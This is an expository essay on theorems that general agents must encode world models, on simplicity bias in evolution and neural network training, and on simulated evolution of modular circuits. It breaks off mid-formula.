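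In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one. Richens and colleagues use the theorem to reply that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, since any agent that generalises to long tasks must have learned the information a world model contains. They also suggest an evolutionary explanation for imagination, planning and related abilities. An animal that might die on its first failure has to get new tasks right without practice. This requires a low failure rate, and therefore a world model. On this account, simple navigation could be enough to select for the model behind these abilities, without any special pressure from social life or uncertain food supplies.

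This may be true of animals, but it has not been proved. The theorem applies to an animal only if it is competent at enough different bets about the same event, and natural selection tested the animal's ancestors only in situations they met.

### Randomised choices and simpler goals

In every bet on the door, the chances of the two sides add up to 1, so a robot that picks a side by tossing a coin wins half the time. Its failure rate never exceeds 0.5, and it behaves the same way however often the door opens. An agent that chooses at random might therefore seem able to avoid learning the probabilities.

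Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that an agent can't avoid this result by randomising if its failure rate is below 0.5, though the estimate becomes somewhat less accurate. For the sticky door, with 1,000 pushes and $\delta = 0.2$, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.022 for an agent that may randomise and 0.016 for one that never does.

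Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent has to handle. Each ten-push bet, written out in full, lists all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes uses goals that offer only two sequences, such as opening the door several times in a row or failing to open it once. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of three openings in a row is 34.3%, the chance of one failure is 30%, and the chance of four openings in a row is 24%. An optimal robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. Both choices are right only if the door opens between about 68% and 72% of the time, which is a narrower range than the eleven bets gave.

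Cifuentes showed that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see the full state of the environment, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. After its bet, the robot can do as well as possible by acting at random, since it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, though it might never find out that it has succeeded. Only the bet takes skill, because the robot must know how often the door opens to choose well.

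As Cifuentes acknowledges, the theorem fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about animals or robots that have to work out where they are. It might also fail if the agent is penalized for delay.

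### Average performance and memory

For partly visible environments, Nayebi instead asks the agent only about future observations. Each task specifies some actions and a possible result, such as "after two steps forward, the camera shows a wall". The agent bets for or against the result before the actions take place. Nayebi also limits the agent's regret only on average over these tasks, so the agent can fail badly at some of them. The agent may also randomise.

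The argument starts from the regret an agent incurs by betting on the less likely side. If one side has a 70% chance and the other 30%, an agent that always picks the less likely side has a regret of $1 - 0.3/0.7 \approx 0.57$. If its average regret on bets like this is 0.05, it can pick that side at most 9% of the time. Mistakes on nearly even bets add almost no regret, so an agent with low regret can still make them. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the agent makes the distinctions that clearly matter to some bet.

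A single even-money bet shows which result the agent should consider more likely, but not how likely. To recover the probability, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds, then varies those odds, much as the ticket price varied in the earlier example. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

Nayebi's theorem on memory shows when an agent has to remember its past, which the classical results on belief states do not. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. Two steps forward will bring it to a wall with probability 0.8 in the first corridor and 0.2 in the second. The robot could tell which corridor it is in from its earlier observations. But if its memory is in the same state in both cases, it must bet the same way in both on whether it will reach the wall, and its average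 regret over the two is 0.375 whichever way it bets. An agent with much lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

One stored bit, set when the robot turned into the second corridor, would be enough memory, without a probability or a map. But the agent does have to store that bit, so this result is about its internal state, which the theorem on fully visible environments doesn't address.

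### Modules, regimes and convergence

Nayebi proves several further results for tasks with more structure. If the tasks fall into separate blocks, such as some about walls and others about battery charge, an agent with low overall regret must have a memory that distinguishes the histories that matter within each block. The guarantee is weaker for blocks that rarely come up, because failures there add little to overall regret.

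Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but it is much weaker than modularity in a network, because the theorem doesn't require separate parts or few connections between them. A memory could mix information about walls and batteries in every unit and still satisfy the theorem, as long as the relevant histories led to different overall states.

A similar result applies to environments that switch between regimes. If the same situation has opposite correct bets in two regimes, the agent's memory must register which regime it is in. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, which affect behaviour across many tasks, but the proof shows only that the memory must differ when the correct bet does.

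The last of these results concerns two agents that face the same tasks. If both have almost no regret and neither stores distinctions that the tasks don't require, their memories must divide histories into the same groups. One robot might mark the first corridor with a 0 and the other with a 1, but a fixed translation would convert one memory into the other. An agent with low regret can still store extra distinctions, and trained networks often have spare capacity, so measurements are needed to determine whether their internal structures converge.

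### What choices cannot reveal

Richens and Everitt worked on both theorems, one about agents that adapt to new environments and the other about agents that adapt to new goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose an environment's state includes both the air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle, which always change together. An agent could learn the probability of each combination and pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which variable drives the other. It would need to know this to cope with someone bending the needle.

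Nayebi identifies another gap. Low regret can force an agent to encode what would probably happen if it took a given action, but it can't in general force the agent to encode what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose two buildings each have a door with two buttons, and each button opens the door half the time. In one building, a hidden switch makes both buttons work or neither. In the other, exactly one works at any moment. A robot that has just pressed the first button without success needs to know which building it is in to say whether the second would have worked, but it can bet correctly on either button without knowing this.

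### Models of part of the world

Full competence is hard to achieve in a large environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the result for agents that are competent only with some actions. An action is "afforded" in a state if it is likely to have its intended effect there. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block with nothing on top of it, but not one across the room.

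Their theorem requires that for most goals made up of afforded actions, the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by no more than some amount $\zeta$. Its policy must then encode the results of those actions with an error of about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}$$

For a depth of 100 and $\zeta = 0.1$, this comes to 0.055. The error may be larger, but if the agent breaks the limit on only 5% of goals, the probability that the error exceeds 0.105 is under 3%. The proof assumes that the agent's failures on different goals are independent. This is doubtful for a trained network, because one missing piece of knowledge could make it fail at many goals at once.

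Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments in which a language model suggested sensible actions for a robot arranging blocks and predicted their results. They compared a search limited to these suggestions with one that considered every action. With three blocks, the limited search found a rewarding arrangement after 2.75 simulations on average, while the full search found none in four. This shows that partial models can save effort, but it doesn't test the theorem, because nobody extracted a model from an agent's policy.

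### Models in value functions

Choices show only which option an agent prefers. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning also store how good they expect each option to be. These estimates are called Q-values, and each one is the total future reward that the agent expects after taking a certain action in a certain state, with later rewards counting for less. If the estimates are right, they satisfy the Bellman equation:

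$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the average, over the possible next states $s'$, of the immediate reward $r$ plus a discount factor $\gamma$ times the expected later reward $V$.

Training normally uses experience of the environment to find the Q-values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Q-values and solves for the transition probabilities $P$. Suppose an action leads to either cell A, worth 1, or cell B, worth 0.5. If the agent values the action at 0.85, it must treat the chance of reaching A as 0.7, because $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. If the action could also lead to a cell C, many combinations of probabilities would fit. A second goal that gave the cells different values would supply another equation for the same probabilities.

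The number of goals needed therefore depends on how random the environment is. In a finite environment without randomness, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards, because the value identifies the next state unless two states have exactly the same value. Ordinary maze goals can be an exception, since cells at equal distances from the goal have equal values. If any action can lead to any state, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. If each action leads to one of at most $N$ known states, $N - 1$ goals with suitable rewards are enough. Extra policies or discount factors generally can't make up for having only one goal.

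Letcher and colleagues needed few goals to recover accurate models in their experiments. In FourRooms, a maze of four connected rooms, they recovered almost perfect models from agents trained on 1 goal in the ordinary version, 4 when wind sometimes moved the agent, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, they used four target positions for the fingertip. The agent's Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012.

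They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, and these were close to optimal in the real simulation on three unfamiliar goals. The original agent had learned values for only four positions, but the model extracted from them was useful for quite different tasks, such as rotating the joints at a certain speed.

Agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models. Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents with networks of various widths and depths, and found a rank correlation of $-0.98$ between an agent's performance and the error of the model extracted from it. All of these agents had the same type of network and learned the same task, so the correlation may not hold for other kinds of agent.

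It is also unclear how much of the Reacher model came from the agent. The extraction procedure starts with a candidate model and adjusts it until it agrees with the Q-values. When the goals don't determine a unique answer, the result can depend on the initial guess, as Letcher and colleagues prove for finite environments. Their guarantee for continuous environments with this kind of reward requires goals that cover the whole state space, and four fingertip positions cover very little of it. Some of the extracted model may therefore come from the form of the candidate model rather than from the agent.

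An experiment with MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, is evidence for the same conclusion. One agent trained on target positions and another on target speeds. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. But the models also shared most of their errors, so the training or extraction method probably shaped both.

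### Encoded, but not necessarily used

None of these theorems establishes that an agent consults a model when it acts. A robot could make the ten-push bets from a stored list of eleven entries, with "more" for thresholds 0 to 6 and "at most" for 7 to 10. Nayebi's formula would give 0.65 for this list, even though the robot never calculates that number or predicts anything. The 20-state environment has $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ possible transitions, so a table with eleven entries for each, or 22,000 in total, would cover all the bets.

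Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They also see an advantage in working from behaviour. Their extraction program receives no information about the transition probabilities except the agent's choices, so the information must come from the agent. Researchers who study a network's internal activity usually train a probe to read a quantity from it, and it can be hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the probe.

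A further argument is that the model must also be encoded in the network's internal activity, because the policy is a function of that activity. This is true only of the network's activity across many goals. During a single goal, the activity needs to contain only enough information to select the next action, and the extraction program has to test the policy on many goals to recover even one probability.

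Researchers usually test whether a network uses a model through causal intervention: they change its internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as if the world were different. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular. By the 2024 theorem, an agent that responds correctly to such changes must already have a causal model, so researchers who assume correct responses have assumed the conclusion. The warning is fair if researchers merely assume correct responses, but an intervention can also show that a network responds incorrectly. The lookup table of bets would fail this test, because changing one entry would alter one bet and leave the other ten unchanged.

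The theorems can also miss knowledge that an agent has. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an excellent model might plan so badly that its choices don't reveal the model. They offer a variant that recovers the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong, from how consistently it acts on them. This variant assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't be used as evidence that the agent has one.

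A more serious limitation is that the tasks determine what the agent has to encode. Nayebi says directly that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". People rarely give a robot goals like opening a door at most six times in ten, and being good at ordinary errands doesn't guarantee being good at such bets. Betting correctly at every threshold in effect requires an agent to get the probability right, so it is not very surprising that its bets reveal the probability.

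Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that many other sets would probably work. Cifuentes's two-sequence goals support this reply. Everyday decisions, such as the maintenance robot's choice between a risky repair and a search for an engineer, can also have the same form. But each decision shows only that one option is better than another. Measuring a probability precisely requires the agent's tasks to include many choices, each depending on whether the probability exceeds a different threshold. Whether any actual agent's training includes enough of these choices is an empirical question.

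The theorems also treat the agent as a black box that turns observations and goals into actions. Wentworth's regulator had to pass all its early information through a summary, and Nayebi's agents have a memory, so those results at least show what that one component must distinguish. Proving that an agent contains a separate model and a planner that uses it would require further assumptions about the agent's internal structure.

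The most natural such assumption is a limit on the agent's size. A table can hold answers for the 22,000 ten-push bets in the 20-state environment, but Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. No physical agent could store a separate answer for every goal, so an agent that handled them all would have to generate its answers from something far more compact.

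## Whether search favours compact solutions

A limit on an agent's size rules out any lookup table that exceeds it. This limit matters for real agents only if evolution and gradient descent tend towards compact solutions, and it leads to organised internal structure only if compact solutions are organised. The evidence that search favours compactness is fairly good, at least for an agent's behaviour, but the evidence that compact solutions are organised is much weaker.

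### How large a lookup table must be

In 2025 Alfred Harwood calculated how short a lookup table can be. Suppose someone knows the length of a program in a closed box and can test its answers, but can't read it. A table has to store every input and output it gets right, so it grows with the number of tests, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. Let the table have $m$ entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let the $i$-th distinct string occur $n_i$ times. Even with the most efficient code, which gives common strings the shortest codewords, the number of bits in the table is at least

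$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{m}{n_i}$$

Harwood's example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to any string. A lookup table containing $m$ strings, none of them repeated, needs $m\log_2 m$ bits, which reaches a million at about 63,000 strings. Each correct answer uses two strings, the input and the output, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table.

The test results don't prove that the program would add zeros to every string, since another function might give the same outputs on all the strings tested. They also don't rule out a program that combines a lookup table with calculation. For instance, a program could square the last digit of a number by finding the digit with arithmetic and looking up its square in a ten-row table.

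The bound also assumes that the table stores its inputs. If the rows are in a fixed order, a row's position can replace its input, and the table needs space only for outputs. Suppose the grid robot's four moves are equally common and its route-finding program takes 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters. The sizes are then:

| Controller | 5 by 5 grid | 100 by 100 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Table with stored inputs | 7,900 bits | 3.1 billion bits |
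| Table with rows in a fixed order | 1,200 bits | 200 million bits |
| Map and route-finder | 10,040 bits | 29,800 bits |

Each table is smaller than the map and route-finder on the small grid but thousands of times larger on the large grid.

Altair uses a length limit in much the same way in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, where an agent is a policy with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. Each policy $\pi$ has a degree of agent structure $s(\pi)$, which might run from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. A lookup table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so a length limit eventually excludes it. If the table can be compressed, the pattern that allowed this becomes part of the shorter policy's structure.

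Altair would like to find a function $g$ such that every remaining policy satisfies

$$s(\pi) \ge g(\ell, t, \delta)$$

where $\ell$ is the length limit, $t$ the running time and $\delta$ the gap between the policy's performance and the ideal. Ideally, $g$ would approach 1 as $t$ grows, $\delta$ shrinks and $\ell$ falls towards the length of an actual agent. A lower limit would exclude the agent as well. Altair admits that the answer might depend on how these quantities approach their limits, and that some policies might perform perfectly without any agent structure.

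### The case for learned search

Altair assumes a length limit, but Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training itself can favour compact policies, especially networks that search. They define search as going through possible actions or plans to find ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the network.

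One of their arguments concerns diverse tasks. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and the agent will face $N$ situations that each require a completely different policy. Training can tune the agent's responses directly, which divides the effort among all $N$ situations. It can also spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits of optimisation in whatever situation arises. Each situation then receives a total of

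$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, suppose $P$ is 10,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes 100 bits of training. Search alone then supplies 100 bits to each situation, however many there are. Tuning alone supplies 1,000 bits to each of 10 situations, but only 10 bits to each of 1,000. Search supplies more than tuning when there are more than 100 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. A chess player's habit of protecting the king is useful in most games, so training doesn't have to instil it separately for every position. The more the situations share, the longer tuned rules can compete with search.

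Their other main argument is that a network of fixed size can't store an unlimited list of responses, so training it to perform well also pushes it to compress. Directions for every turn in a long maze can take up more space than a general program for solving mazes. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver even when it uses only one maze.

Computation time, however, counts against search, just as delay counted against the grid robot's route-finder. A tuned network did the heavy computation during training and can respond in a single pass. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* gives this as one reason machine learning has favoured systems without separate components. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly expect that penalising description length will encourage learned search and that penalising running time will discourage it. They also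 conjecture that the smallest logic circuit for a task never contains a search. Each step of a circuit's computation needs its own gates, so a long search requires a large circuit.

A search procedure may also be hard to reach by small improvements, since half a search algorithm may be useless.

### Why simple outputs are common

Another argument for compactness applies to many systems besides agents. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle et al., 2022) illustrates it with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing at random on $M$ keys produces any particular string of 1,000 digits with probability $1/M^{1000}$. But if a computer runs what the monkey types, the 21-character program `print "01" 500 times;` is enough to produce a 1,000-digit string, and the monkey types it with probability $1/M^{21}$. Random programs therefore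 produce regular patterns far more often than irregular ones.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a similar result for systems that are much less powerful than a programming language. Each system has a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as the physics that folds an RNA sequence into a shape. For random inputs, the probability of an output $x$ is limited to roughly

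$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(x)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $x$, usually from a compression algorithm, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the system. The tendency to find solutions with short descriptions more often than complicated ones is called simplicity bias. For RNA molecules 55 letters long, $a$ was 0.32, so ten more units of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about nine. There are roughly $10^{33}$ such sequences and $10^{13}$ shapes, and half of the sequences fold into less than 0.1% of the shapes.

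The argument requires a nonlinear rule with many possible outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and outputs that don't merely look random. The rule must also be simple. Dingle and colleagues tested a rule built from a 32 by 32 grid of random numbers, followed by a threshold like that of a simple artificial neuron. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones weren't especially simple, because they depended on the details of the random grid.

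The formula gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* links these rare simple outputs to unusually simple inputs, of which there are few. Researchers also do not yet know which systems show the bias towards simple outputs, as *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes.

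### Simplicity bias in evolution

Natural selection acts only on variants that arise, so if mutations produce simple forms more often, evolution may favour them even when they are no more useful. Johnston and colleagues tested this by simulating square tiles that stick together to form flat shapes. Each genome specified up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges would stick. Every shape made of exactly 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness.

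There are 13,079,255 such shapes. The 17 most symmetrical ones are just over a millionth of the total, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that evolved. Johnston and colleagues also generated 100 million genomes at random, without selection, and found that the frequency of each shape in this sample predicted how often it evolved.

Similar patterns appear in real molecules. Among 34,287 protein complexes from a public database, the most common arrangements needed few distinct types of contact between their parts. RNA molecules of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million shapes, but a sample of 40,554 natural sequences folded into only 17,603 of these. A shape's frequency in nature had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. In a model of yeast cell division with 156 parameters, random parameters produced the real yeast's chemical rhythm more often than any other,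 and it was also the simplest rhythm they produced.

The tile experiment is the strongest evidence here because selection did not favour any of the 16-tile shapes over the others, whereas symmetry in real proteins may also be useful. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weaker for complex traits that depend on many genes. The bias also appears in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a computer model of how bodies develop, but *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* cautions that clear evidence from real development will be harder to obtain.

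### Simplicity bias in neural networks

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the genome and the function the network computes is the output. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. The researchers trained each network on 64 combinations and tested it on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and one chosen at random does no better than guessing on the test.

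Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of simplicity bias to find out whether it explains why networks do better than this. In one type of network, starting with a wider spread of random weights weakens the bias. Networks with a narrow spread did much better on simple target functions than networks with a wide spread, although both fitted the training set perfectly. Both did badly on very complex targets.

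Even a strong bias towards simple functions may not outweigh the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with description length $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. This is roughly what happened with the narrow spread. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 110 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 10. With the wide spread, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but random weights mostly produced complex functions because there were so many of them.

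Mingard and colleagues used these probabilities, along with how well functions of each complexity could fit the data, to predict fairly accurately the complexity of the functions that gradient descent would find. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs were too large for the full calculation, but a wider spread of initial weights again led to more errors. They think recent large models probably owe much of their success to other biases, which arise during training.

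All these results concern how simple behaviour is. The grid robot's table and its map with a route-finder compute the same function, so the function's description length is the same for both. A bias towards simple functions may explain why a network generalises, but it doesn't show which mechanism the network uses.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory can distinguish between mechanisms with the same behaviour because it takes into account how many settings of the weights come close to each solution. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between $-1$ and 1, and a loss of $a^2b^2$. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross. About 5.6% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss were $a^2 + b^2$, which has only one perfect solution, about 0.008% would.

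The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly this region shrinks as the permitted loss decreases. A solution with a low $\lambda$ works almost as well at many nearby settings, so its weights don't have to be very precise. In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much lower.

Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates it as data arrive. The probability of a region of settings is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the region's free energy. Leaving out smaller terms,

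$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and $\lambda = 10$, and solution B has a loss of 0.008 and $\lambda = 100$:

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 1,951 |
| 600,000 | 6,133 | 6,130 |
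| 1,000,000 | 10,138 | 9,382 |

B's better fit gives it an advantage of 0.002 per example, but its greater complexity adds a penalty of $90\log n$. The two balance at about 600,000 examples, so under the theory A is more probable below that number and B above it. The change is abrupt. With 10,000 fewer examples, A is about 100 million times as probable as B, and with 10,000 more, the ratio is reversed. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) applies the same trade-off to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training examples.

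When two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower $\lambda$, and *Patterning* (2026) uses this to predict which of several equally accurate algorithms a network will learn. Bayesian learning would therefore favour a map over a table if the table required more precise weights. A large table plausibly would, since each row adds a constraint on the weights. However, a low $\lambda$ does not by definition mean a short program.

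It is also unclear whether gradient descent follows the Bayesian rule, which *Math for AI safety* calls a central open question. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, with regret in place of loss. They then trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the others. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese's location if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, its regret fell sharply and its estimated $\lambda$ rose sharply.

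This fits the theory, although simple rules might also come first because gradient descent learns them faster. Simplicity is not the same as organisation, however. The simplest policy was a crude rule that ignored the location of the cheese, and the most complex was the one that went straight to it. A preference for simplicity can therefore keep an agent using an ad hoc solution until it has enough experience to make a better one worthwhile.

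### Where evolution and gradient descent agree

The tile experiment used mutation and selection, while Mingard and colleagues used gradient descent, but in both cases random sampling predicted much of the outcome. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a more direct connection between the two processes. In their simplest procedure, a program adds a small random number to each weight of a network and keeps the change only if the loss doesn't rise. Because of this filter, the average change is in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. As the mutations become very small, the process becomes a form of gradient descent with random noise, and averaging over many independent runs removes the noise.

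Another version sometimes accepts harmful mutations. If it has probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$ of accepting a mutation that raises the loss by $\Delta L$, the averaged weights follow ordinary gradient descent with a step size of $\eta = \beta\sigma^2/2$. Here $\sigma$ is the typical change in each weight, and a higher $\beta$ means stricter selection.

In simulations, the researchers averaged 1,000 runs for a network with 90 weights and 100 runs for one with 7,489 parameters. The averaged networks were almost the same as those gradient descent produced, but random mutation is much less efficient. In the larger network, a typical mutation has a length of about $87\sigma$, but the average progress downhill is about $0.4\sigma$, less than 0.5% of that length.

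The match fails when mutations are too large for the local slope to predict their effects. It also doesn't extend to populations whose members exchange information or to changes in a network's architecture. All three occur in natural selection, where a single mutation can duplicate a whole gene, sexual reproduction recombines two genomes, and brains can gain new regions. These larger changes may let evolution reach designs that small steps would miss.

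Evolution may also favour compact agents more strongly than training does. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, but evolution changes DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it favours brains with a compressible structure. If so, evolution and training could follow the same local gradients and still produce agents with different internal structures.

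### From compact to organised

Even if search favours compact solutions, those solutions need not have separate parts. If the grid robot's world has a single long wall, the shortest controller may be a rule for getting past it, with no map or route-finder. If the walls form a regular pattern, the controller might calculate their positions as part of its rule for moving. A separate map saves space only when the walls are irregular and the robot has many goals.

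Compression can also remove the boundaries between parts. When two procedures share some steps, a program can be shorter if it performs those steps once and uses the results for both. It is then harder to change one procedure without affecting the other.

There is some evidence that simplicity can encourage modularity. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (*Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, 2018) simulated evolution with mutations that favoured simple patterns, and found that modularity could evolve because these mutations tended to preserve structures that had already appeared. But they built the bias towards simplicity into the mutations. Johnston and colleagues suggest that simple components withstand mutations better, so they can acquire new functions, such as binding to another protein, without losing their old ones. This might help modularity to evolve,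 but they didn't test whether it does.

Alex Flint's planner is a more serious difficulty. It mixes modelling with planning and never stores an overall model of the world. Its instructions are only a few lines long, so a limit on description length like Altair's would not exclude it. Its main disadvantage is that it generally needs more computation.

A commenter in the same discussion described how separate parts could arise for this reason. The commenter imagined a computer that sends out simple robots each day, picks the designs that collected the most of some resource, and sends out more like them. Like an evolving virus, this system has no obvious world model. To speed up the process, the computer could use video from the robots to train a predictor of how well new designs would work, then search for designs with high predicted scores. The system would now have a clear world model and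 planning process. However, the commenter suspected that this was just one way of organising information for action, and that natural processes might not use it.

A penalty on computation might therefore favour a planner with a separate world model over one that mixes planning and world model together. But the same penalty favours tuned rules over any kind of planner, as Hubinger and colleagues argued. The separate design can win only if the agent's tasks are too varied for tuned rules to cover and computation is penalised heavily enough to make the mixed planner uncompetitive. These arguments don't show how often evolution or gradient descent meets both conditions.

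## Evolution experiments in computer simulation

Researchers can use simulated evolution to test whether separate parts depend on varied tasks or on a penalty for extra machinery, by changing those conditions and seeing whether such parts evolve. A program starts with a population of random networks, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with random mutations, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Researchers can then examine the wiring of the best networks.

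Selection for one fixed goal usually produces a non-modular design, with many connections between its parts. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) give two reasons in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*: non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, and they usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because many different mutations add links between modules, and at least one of them nearly always raises fitness.

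### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

The best-known example is an electronic circuit from *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Thompson ran the evolution in software but tested each design on a real chip, whose logic cells a computer could rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This was hard because the chip had no clock and each cell passed on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

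The program began with 50 random designs for a block of 100 cells. It loaded each design onto the chip, played both tones, and scored the design by how much its average output voltage differed between them. The best design in the first generation put out 5 volts for both tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best design made no errors that Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then used a form of causal intervention, holding cells at constant values to find which ones the behaviour depended on. The working circuit used only 32 cells. Holding certain cells constant made the circuit perform worse even though no wire led from them to the output, and one of them was essential. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

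The circuit generalised despite its tangled wiring. Thompson had tested it on only two frequencies during evolution, but its output was also steady and correct for other tones above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. Its performance did depend on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made some errors when Thompson cooled the chip to 23.5°C or heated it to 43°C. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the fitness of the best design fell by about 7%. Another design in the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

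Engineers divide circuits into parts with few interactions so that they can understand each part separately. Selection on output voltage does not favour circuits that are easier to understand, and Thompson had not biased the encoding of the designs towards modules either.

### Goals that share sub-goals

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a way to evolve modules without rewarding them directly. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which put out 0 only when both inputs are 1 and are sufficient to build any logical function. One goal was to compute

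$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Every 20 generations, Kashtan and Alon changed the AND to an OR or changed it back. Both goals contain the same two XORs, and only the way of combining them differs. These are modularly varying goals, which change over time but always consist of the same sub-goals.

In one pair of examples, the fixed goal led to a tangled circuit of 10 gates, while the varying goals led to an 11-gate circuit with three modules, one for each XOR and one for the final AND or OR. When the goal changed, mutations rewired only a few connections.

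Another task used an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns in each half count as objects, and the network must report whether both halves contain an object or, under the alternative goal, whether at least one does. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) later repeated this task. With a fixed goal, the evolved networks had a median modularity score Q of 0.18. Varying the goal at the most effective rate raised it to roughly 0.4, but slower changes had less effect.

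Varying goals favour modules because a modular network can adapt to a new goal with a few mutations, while a network without modules may need changes in many places. Evolution also reached a solution sooner when goals switched than when the goal was fixed, especially on hard problems. In the logic circuits, if one goal took ten times as long as another to reach when fixed, its speedup from switching was about five times as large.

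Kashtan and colleagues explained these results with a model simple enough to solve exactly. A matrix $A$ turns a list of inputs $v$ into a list of outputs, and each entry $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from input $j$ to output $i$. Its fitness is

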